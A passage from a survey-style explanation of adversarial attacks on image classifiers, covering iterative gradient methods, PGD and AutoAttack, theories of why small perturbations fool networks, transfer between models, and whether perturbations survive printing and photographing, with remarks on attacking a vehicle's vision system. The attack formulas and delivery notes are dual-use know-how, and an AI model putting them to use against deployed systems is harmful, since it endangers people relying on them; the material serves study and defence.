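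Only one of the two values has changed by the full amount allowed. This also happens in real images. Kurakin and colleagues note that the iterative methods do not always end on the border of the permitted range, and that their perturbations look finer than those of FGSM. FGSM changes every pixel value that has a nonzero slope by the full amount, whether or not that much change helps.

The example is a favorable case for the method because the peak for u lies on a whole number. If the peak were at 2.5, the slope would still be positive at 2, so the next step would move u to 3. The slope there is negative, so the following step would move u back to 2, and it would alternate between the two values until the attack stopped. The example also has only one peak, whereas the loss of a real network has many, and a method that always moves uphill may end on a low one.

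### Choosing the wrong label in advance

So far the attack is untargeted, meaning it accepts any wrong label. It lowers the score for "school bus", and whichever category ends up with the highest score becomes the new label. Kurakin and colleagues found the resulting mistakes "uninteresting" on ImageNet, where many categories are similar. Their example was mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

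They therefore added a targeted attack, one that aims at a single chosen label. Its target is the category to which the network gives the lowest score on the original photograph:

y_LL = the category y with the smallest p(y | X)

Xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₖ − α · sign(∇J(Xₖ, y_LL)) }

Unlike in the earlier formula, the loss now contains the target instead of the true label, and a minus sign replaces the plus. Lowering the loss for the target raises its score. The step size, the number of steps and the clip stay the same. This method is called the iterative least-likely-class method, but the formula doesn't require the least likely class. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), attacks of this family become targeted through the same changes of label and sign, with any class as the target.

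The caption in the ENISA report leaves open whether guacamole was the attack's target, but the label suggests that it was. An untargeted attack on an image of a school bus would be more likely to produce the label of another vehicle, such as a minibus.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how strong this tendency is. They tested adversarial examples made on one network against others and collected 289,244 cases in which the second network gave a wrong label. In 71 per cent of these cases, the wrong label was already among that network's top five for the unaltered photograph. When the photograph showed a dog or another canine, 85 per cent of the wrong labels were canines too. These results apply imperfectly to the school bus, because the study tested transfer between networks, with a perturbation budget of 38, and errors stayed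 within the family less often for man-made objects than for living things. Still, guacamole is very unlikely to have been among the top five labels for a bus that scored 1.00.

The label also has a history. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, a tutorial from 2017 with code that anyone can run, attacks Inception v3 with a photograph of a cat and "arbitrarily" picks guacamole as the target. The budget is 2, and the attack takes 100 steps. The tutorial prints the loss for guacamole along the way, and from the loss one can work out the score:

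| Step | Loss for "guacamole" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.19 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.99 |

Most of the change happens between the tenth and thirtieth steps, and the other steps add little. Athalye describes the result as visually indistinguishable from the original.

Athalye's code changes each pixel value in proportion to its slope, whereas the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues uses only the slope's sign. Both then clip the result in the same way. So the tutorial's exact method cannot have produced the school bus image unless ENISA used the name loosely in its caption. The tutorial does show that guacamole was already a stock target for this network a few years before the school bus figure appeared.

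Whoever made the figure most likely chose guacamole as the target. They may instead have used the least-likely-class method, and guacamole happened to have the lowest score. The score of 0.98 doesn't help identify the method, because untargeted attacks can also produce confident mistakes. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked with plain FGSM misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average score of 97.6 per cent for the wrong answers.

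### The test on 50,000 photographs

None of these methods guarantees a wrong label, so their success has to be measured. Kurakin and colleagues tested all three on an Inception v3 model trained by other researchers, using all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and budgets from 2 to 128.

Even with the smallest budgets, FGSM cut the share of correct labels by half. Raising the budget to 32 made little further difference. Above 32, the share fell slowly to almost nothing at 128, but by then the noise was so strong that people could not recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method removed more correct labels than FGSM at budgets below 48, but did not improve above 48. The least-likely-class method removed the correct label from most photographs even with a fairly small budget.

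They presented these results as a graph, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives exact figures for the same photographs and a version of Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained themselves. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the network labelled correctly. The FGSM row comes from a network at an earlier stage of training, so its accuracy on unaltered photographs is slightly lower.

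| Attack | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Basic iterative method | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

These figures are good evidence for the argument's first premise. With a budget of 4, the iterative least-likely-class method reduced the share of correctly labelled photographs to 5.5 per cent, so the school bus is not an isolated case. Kurakin and colleagues judged that people see perturbations of up to 16 as slight noise, if they see them at all. They did not test this with viewers, but a budget of 4 is well below 16.

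The table counts any wrong label as a success, so it doesn't show how often the least-likely-class method produced the target label, as it must to make a picture like the guacamole one.

The table's results for the basic iterative method are odd, because accuracy levels off at about a quarter and quadrupling the budget from 4 to 16 lowers it by only about two percentage points. By contrast, Dong and colleagues report that ten steps of the same method misled Inception v3 in 100 per cent of cases, against 72.3 per cent for FGSM, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also reports 100 per cent. The table counts photographs that the network got wrong from the start as successes for the attack, so they cannot explain the gap. About a third of the photographs that the network had labelled correctly before the attack were still labelled correctly after it.

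A clue comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the scores p and the logits z:

∇J = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ ∇zᵢ over all other categories i

When the network is nearly certain of the true label y, p_y is almost 1 and all the other scores are almost 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so small values do no harm unless they are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The sign is then zero too, and the image does not change, whatever the budget. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a network for small photographs. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero, and a gradient attack achieved nothing. When they divided the logits by a constant, which changes the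 scores but never the label, the gradient was no longer mostly zero and the attack worked much better.

A vanishing gradient could explain why the attack failed on about a quarter of the photographs at every budget, and why the least-likely-class method has no such floor. With the target in the place of y, the first factor is close to −1 when the target's score is close to zero, so the gradient is strong where the untargeted attack has none. The top-five figures also fit this explanation. At ε = 16, the basic iterative method left the true label in first place for 25.9 per cent of photographs and among the first five for 28.8 per cent, so it usually either left the true label on top or pushed it out of the first five. However, Kurakin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the perfect scores that other groups obtained with the same network design.

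Dong and colleagues' own contribution was a variant with momentum. At each step it adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a fading sum of the earlier ones, and then moves by the sign of that sum:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇J(Xₖ, y) / ‖∇J(Xₖ, y)‖₁

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and μ determines how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. With μ = 0, the method is the basic iterative method. Momentum steadies the direction of the updates and can carry the image past a low local maximum of the loss to a higher one. Both versions fooled Inception v3, the network used to compute the perturbations, every time. When Dong and colleagues showed the same images to a different network, Inception v4, the momentum version misled it in 48.8 per cent of cases and the plain version in 22.8 per cent. They think the plain method fits its perturbation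 too closely to the network used to compute it.

### Projected gradient descent

Researchers now seldom use the name "basic iterative method" and usually refer to projected gradient descent (PGD) instead, following *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). PGD is a much older and more general technique for minimizing a function within a permitted region. Each round takes a step down the gradient, then projects the result onto the nearest permitted point. When the region contains every image within ε of the original by the max norm, clipping produces this point. The attack applies PGD to the negative of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues described repeated FGSM as "essentially" PGD.

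The basic iterative method starts from the original photograph and involves no randomness, so running it again gives the same result. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the perturbation budget, which allowed them to repeat the attack from many starting points and keep the most damaging result. Usage of the term projected gradient descent (PGD) varies. Croce and Hein credit PGD to both Mądry's group and the group that introduced the basic iterative method, and they allow either starting point. By that definition, the basic iterative method is one form of PGD.

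Mądry and colleagues also used the random starts to explore the loss. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images, taken from a set of handwritten digits and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The runs for each image ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the peaks were all nearly the same height, with no outliers. If that holds generally, it matters little which peak an attack reaches, and a network that withstands PGD should withstand any other attack that relies on the gradient. Mądry and colleagues offered this as a conjecture and acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

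The strength of the attack matters most when researchers test a network trained to resist attacks. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that photograph, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD had an accuracy of 56.1 per cent against FGSM, 50.0 per cent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent against twenty, all with a budget of 8.

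Croce and Hein showed how much such tests can miss. Besides the vanishing gradient, they blamed the fixed step size, which keeps an attack hopping back and forth across a peak like the value u with its peak at 2.5. Their version of PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step and returns to the best image so far when the loss stops rising. They combined four attacks under the name AutoAttack:

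- adaptive PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss
- adaptive PGD with a loss built from ratios of logits, which multiplying all the logits by a constant cannot disguise
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradient and submits up to 5,000 altered images

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, all of which proposed ways to make networks robust. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

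That recommendation has largely prevailed. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely accepted and draws on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks that uses it. The ranking includes 30 ImageNet networks tested with a max-norm budget of 4. PGD requires less computation and remains the everyday check. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, still calls it a standard attack and uses typical settings of 20 steps from a random start, with three restarts, keeping the worst result. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results for both attacks and uses ten steps of PGD for routine comparisons between training and test images.

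PGD and AutoAttack give different results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists 17 robust ImageNet networks tested with both on the same 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 4. AutoAttack produced lower accuracy even though PGD had 100 steps, and the difference for most networks was between 2 and 6 percentage points. One network's accuracy was 48.4 per cent under PGD and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack. Implementations of the same attack also vary in effectiveness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that researchers often assess attacks with flawed methods, and presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations by how well they expose a network's worst-case weaknesses.

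## Why such small changes are enough

A network that copes well with random noise can still fail on almost every photograph when each pixel value is changed by a deliberately chosen 4. Researchers have proposed several explanations but have not settled on one. The oldest one still widely used is that the small changes to individual pixels add up.

### Many small pushes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A perturbation δ changes this score by

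w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

When the signs are chosen as in FGSM, the score grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

Inception v3 takes 268,203 pixel values as input. If a score were a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either +0.0001 or −0.0001, changing each value by 1 in the direction that raises the score would raise it by 0.0001 × 268,203, or about 26.8. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the typical shift would be 0.0001 × √268,203, or about 0.05. The chosen change shifts the score about 518 times as much as a typical random one, although both are the same size by all three norms.

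The school bus captions imply that guacamole's logit rose by about 9 or more relative to the school bus's. If the linear score represents the gap between those two logits, a budget of 1 is enough for this change when two thirds of the signs are right, and a budget of 4 is enough when 54 per cent are. Random guessing gets almost exactly half of the signs right, and the chance that it would shift the score by 9 with a budget of 1 is below 1 in 10^6,000. This is why gradient attacks find errors so reliably even though errors make up a vanishingly small share of nearby images.

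The photograph may affect the score less than the perturbation does. With the same weights and random signs, a grey image with every value at 128 typically contributes about 6.6 to the score, a quarter of what the imperceptible perturbation contributes. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds more to a faint signal that matches its weights than to much stronger signals that don't.

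Deep networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that researchers at the time commonly thought deep networks were highly non-linear. For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored template. FGSM still made it misread 55.4 per cent of handwritten digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent. Networks of this kind handle ordinary variation poorly, so they are not a practical replacement.

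### Where the linear argument falls short

In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet results, a budget sixteen times larger did not do far more damage, and repeating FGSM in small steps improved the attack. Both results contradict the assumption that the loss rises in a straight line.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. To test the linear assumption, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version passes from one region to the next. The line crossed many regions, whereas a strict reading of the linear argument would put both images in the same one. In one comparison, the median FGSM line crossed regions 1.36 times as densely as a line in a random direction. Along the FGSM line, the gradient differed from its starting value by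 more than 250 per cent on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur say that this falsifies the argument's core assumption. It does show that the linear approximation doesn't describe the network accurately, but an attack can still succeed as long as enough of the gradient's signs stay correct. The average error in the gradient doesn't measure how many did.

They also found that networks trained to resist perturbations crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are "too linear". Under the formula ε·m·n, however, a linear model with small enough weights resists small changes well, so "steepness" is probably a better name for the fault than "linearity".

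This argument does not explain why training would produce weights that respond to patterns people cannot see.

### Useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns these small changes alter help the network label ordinary photographs. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it means anything to a person.

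"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, or fragile. Suppose a faint texture raises certain pixel values by 2 in photographs of buses and lowers them by 2 in all others. A network could identify buses from the texture alone, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 4 could reverse it.

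To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
2. They gave each training photograph a new target label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. They altered the photograph slightly until the network gave it the target label, and stored it under that label.
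4. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they drew the target at random for each photograph. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that the target for every dog, for instance, was "cat". The table shows the percentage of test photographs that the new networks labelled correctly. The second column is for a simplified version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

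| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, targets by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would get 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every ordinary dog a cat and get almost nothing right. The new network recognised cats even though it never saw a normal-looking cat with the label "cat". It must have learned to do so from the perturbations.

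In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a network that adversarial training had made robust and rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features this network used. A new network trained on these photographs in the usual way, without any attacks, was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network's features to build the photographs instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends partly on the training data, and a standard design with standard training need not produce a fragile network.

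### The published replies

The journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019, with answers from the original group. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack had added faint traces of robust features to the altered images. He tested this with a simple linear model that could use only robust features. Trained on the random-target set, it correctly classified 23.5 per cent of CIFAR-10's test photographs, so leakage explains part of that result, and a more capable model might have found more. Goh compares his figure with 88 per cent, but that number matches the ImageNet column of the table; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent. Trained on the fixed-rule set, his model reached 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing. He concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule result.

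Eric Wallace proposed that the new network was simply copying the old one through its labels. He showed that a network can also learn from another model's ordinary mistakes. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description but deny that it is a rival explanation. A weak model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new model trained on that label learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true. If the old network had relied on patterns that predict nothing, copying it would not have helped on new photographs.

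*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most damaging reply to a strong reading of the thesis. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it pushed one network towards the target label while keeping ten similar networks on the correct label. With a budget of 8, the attack fooled the target network 98.6 per cent of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, the new network labelled only 2.5 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned to give the visible objects their shifted labels and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

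Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise, and one training label in ten is wrong. On a scale from −1 to 1, a simple rule still classifies the images correctly when each pixel value changes by up to 0.9. A deep network trained until it memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so overfitting to the wrong labels caused this failure.

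Engstrom and colleagues answer that they never meant to exclude such bugs. They claim that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as useful fragile features exist, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict that. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Later papers have questioned what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reasons that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged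 the perturbations that several networks produced for the same image, which cancelled much of the noise and revealed a frog-like shape in one case. This fits the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured in human viewers. It is therefore safer to describe the fragile features as patterns that people ignore than as patterns that mean nothing to them.

### Distances in a space with many dimensions

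Another group of explanations is based on the number of dimensions, with little reference to what a network has learned. An image with 268,203 pixel values is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a decision boundary separates the points that get one label from those that get another.

Suppose someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every pixel value of a photograph, and the network mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies. If the network's decision boundary is flat, it lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original, a Euclidean distance of about 23. The noise itself has a Euclidean norm of about 10 × 518, or 5,180. The nearest error is therefore more than 200 times closer than a typical noisy copy, because nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary. A distance of 23 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by less than a twentieth of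 a step.

The problem remains when the boundary is curved, because a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of 23 from an error, whatever the boundary's shape. On this view, any network that makes occasional mistakes under noise has mistakes close to nearly every input, and only a search will find them.

The school bus perturbation was fitted to one photograph, but an attacker doesn't always need a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single perturbations that each mislead a network on most natural images, and explained them by correlations between different parts of the decision boundary. If the boundary lies in a similar direction from many photographs, the same perturbation can move most of them across it.

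Ilyas and colleagues object that theories based on dimension often fail to explain what happens in practice. Their rebuilt training set supports this objection, because networks trained on images of the same size were fragile in one case and fairly robust in the other. Dimension can make small perturbations powerful, but something else must determine how close the decision boundary is to the images.

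### Too many features in too little room

Recent work looks inside the network for that something. A layer passes on a list of d numbers, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than this has to let some of them overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When the next layer reads off feature j, it gets

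aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features i

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so it stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising every one of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the target's reading. The arithmetic is that of the linear argument, applied to features instead of pixel values.

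Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence, so they could recalculate the true label after every attack. The network had to pass the evidence through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With three classes per dimension, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

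They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, when this layer had two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The strongest evidence therefore comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use, since the two-dimensional version labelled only 58.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

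Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Networks that arranged features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so how features are arranged matters too. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, they could show only that robust versions seem to have less superposition, which they inferred from how well another network could reconstruct the classifier's internal activity. No method exists for changing the superposition in a real network without changing anything else.

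The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is cautious about both papers. It notes that Stevinson and colleagues' attack formula doesn't by itself establish that superposition causes the weakness, and that their evidence from deep networks consists of correlations at the output layer. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since the model had a single score and no layer in which to pack features, yet FGSM still made it misclassify images.

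The guacamole network doesn't fit this explanation neatly either. Inception v3 calculates its 1,000 logits from 2,048 numbers, so the categories don't have to overlap there. Overlap could still arise in earlier layers, or because training leaves many of the available dimensions nearly unused, as Stevinson and colleagues observed in networks without a narrow layer.

### Why other networks make the same mistake

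Transfer is the hardest fact for any of these accounts to explain, and it has been known since the field began. Szegedy and colleagues discovered it with three small networks that recognised digits, two trained on one half of the data and the third on the other half. They expected the smallest perturbation that misleads a network to be an accident of that network's training. Yet digits altered to mislead a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5 to 8 per cent in networks trained on the other, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by about two thirds, the error rates rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while equally strong noise still caused error rates below 3 per cent.

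Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that errors lie in rare "pockets" scattered densely among the correctly classified images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this makes it hard to explain why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another, since two networks would have no reason to have their pockets in the same places. They found errors over broad stretches of the line that an attack follows. On the linear view, a perturbation works on any network whose gradient points in a roughly similar direction, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights.

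Linear behaviour should also make different networks give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits to fool a deep network and tested them on a plain linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The template network matched the deep network 54.3 per cent of the time when both were wrong, still well above the 11 per cent expected from choosing randomly among the nine wrong digits. Linear behaviour therefore explains much of the agreement, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that it doesn't explain all of it.

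Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data. Networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses one of these features causes every network that uses it to misclassify the image. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, whose perturbations came from a single ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this set also misclassified the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often. A new network learned nothing from Nakkiran's perturbations, and these also rarely transferred. They produced the intended wrong label on a freshly trained network 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary PGD examples.

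The superposition account similarly attributes transfer to how networks arrange their features. In their artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With unrelated inputs, each training run arranged the features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33 per cent. When correlations linked all the classes, every run produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. Dimension alone does not predict transfer, because two networks can both have errors near an input but in different directions.

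### What each account predicts

| Account | Prediction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One direction works for many images and over a range of budgets | Why training produces such weights |
| Fragile features | Perturbations can teach a new network the real classes | Examples like Nakkiran's, which teach nothing |
| High-dimensional geometry | If noise causes some errors, much smaller chosen changes will too | Why errors transfer |
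| Superposition | Networks with more overlap are weaker, and the overlaps show where to push | Weakness in models with nothing to pack |

Most of these explanations are compatible. A fragile feature can be a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixel values, which a network detects by adding up small contributions, as the linear argument describes. High-dimensional geometry explains why random noise almost never disturbs that sum, and superposition could explain how an adversarial change spreads to unrelated categories. In every account that explains transfer, it depends on what the two networks have in common, so an attacker who builds a substitute for a carmaker's network should do better by training it on data similar to the carmaker's.

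The fragile-feature and superposition accounts disagree about where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how faintly it appears in the photographs. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it shares a direction with other features. An experiment that reduced this sharing in a full-sized classifier, while keeping the photographs and accuracy the same, would help decide between the two accounts, but there is not yet a way to control superposition in real networks.

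## Whether the perturbation survives a camera

The argument's second premise is that an attacker can deliver the perturbation to the network inside a vehicle. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, distinguish digital attacks, which modify the input image directly, from physical attacks, which alter something in the real world that a sensor then records. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) likewise separates changes in pixel space from printed patterns that reach the network through a camera.

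A digital attack requires an intruder to break in and gain write access to the image data between the camera and the neural network. The intruder could then add a perturbation exactly as computed. Each new frame would need its own perturbation, unless the intruder used a universal one.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes an attacker who has no control over the vehicle's systems but can modify objects it relies on, such as road signs. The perturbation has to survive printing, changes of light and viewpoint, and the camera's own errors. A physical adversarial example is an altered object or print that still misleads a model under these conditions.

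### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations survive a camera in the paper that introduced the basic iterative method. They made no effort to adapt the perturbations to the camera. The experiment had four steps:

1. They printed original and altered images side by side on an office printer, a Ricoh MP C5503, at 600 dots per inch. Each sheet had QR codes in its corners.
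2. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead.
3. Software used the QR codes to correct the perspective and cut out each image as a square of its original size.
4. Inception v3 classified the squares.

The researchers deliberately left the lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled, though they did not look for extreme conditions. If the software missed a QR code, they discarded the whole photograph, which typically removed 3 to 6 per cent of the images.

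For each attack and perturbation budget they ran the experiment twice, with 102 images each time. In one run they picked the images at random. In the other they preselected images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack and confidently mislabelled after it, scoring the wrong label at least 0.8 and ranking the true label outside the top five. The preselection simulates an attacker who can choose which picture to display and test it on the network beforehand.

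They measured the loss with a destruction rate. Let A be the set of images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Then

d = (number of images in A that the network labels correctly after the transformation) / (number of images in A)

The transformation here is printing, photographing and cropping, but the definition works for any other. The table shows the destruction rates in per cent.

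| Attack and choice of images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random | 61.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| FGSM, preselected | 49.5 | 32.4 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| Basic iterative method, random | 71.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Basic iterative method, preselected | 80.8 | 77.5 | 64.7 | 60.0 |
| Least-likely-class method, random | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 72.2 |
| Least-likely-class method, preselected | 93.1 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 87.5 |

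On digital files, the least-likely-class method is the strongest of the three attacks and FGSM the weakest, but photographing the images reverses this ranking, and FGSM's perturbations survive best. With a budget of 4 and randomly chosen images, the least-likely-class method cut the share of correct labels to 9.8 per cent on the digital files. It had almost no effect on the photographs, where the share was 75.8 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for photographs of the unaltered images.

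FGSM with a budget of 16 did much better. The network labelled only 36.4 per cent of those photographs correctly, compared with 79.8 per cent of the unaltered ones. A perturbation that people see as slight noise, if at all, can therefore survive a printer and a phone camera. Each random-image rate at this budget is based on only about 50 to 80 successful attacks, so small differences in the table could easily be chance, but the gap between 12.5 and 72.2 per cent is far too large to be.

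The school bus picture resembles the preselected images because its wrong label has a score of 0.98. If it behaved like the preselected images made with the basic iterative method, printing it and photographing the print with a phone would have a 60 per cent chance of restoring the label "school bus" at a budget of 16, and a 78 per cent chance at a budget of 4. If the attack targeted guacamole, the rows for the least-likely-class method are probably a better guide, and they show fewer attacks surviving. An attack that survived might still not produce the label "guacamole", since the destruction rate counts any wrong label as survival.

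### Why the subtler perturbations are lost

The iterative methods recompute the gradient at each step, so they fit the perturbation to the exact pixel values of one image more closely than FGSM does. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the iterative methods' higher destruction rates to this closer fit, because printing and photographing the image change all of those values slightly.

The preselected images support this explanation. With FGSM, confident mistakes survived the camera better than marginal ones, but with the iterative methods the destruction rate was higher among the preselected images at every budget. Kurakin and colleagues had not expected the iterative result. They suggest that these methods often reach high confidence through delicate adjustments that the camera destroys.

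To find which part of the process destroys adversarial examples, they applied simpler transformations to 1,000 digital images with a perturbation budget of 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5 per cent of the examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method, and fewer than 20 per cent of those from the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80 or 90 per cent for the iterative methods, though no transformation destroyed every example.

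Blur weakens a perturbation much more than a change of brightness does. Suppose a perturbation adds 4 to one pixel value and subtracts 4 from its neighbour. Brightening the picture adds the same number to both pixels, so the difference of 8 remains. Blurring replaces each value with an average of its surroundings, and the average of +4 and −4 is zero. If the perturbation had added 4 to a whole patch of pixels, the average would still be 4. Coarse patterns therefore survive blur better than fine ones, but they are also easier for people to see.

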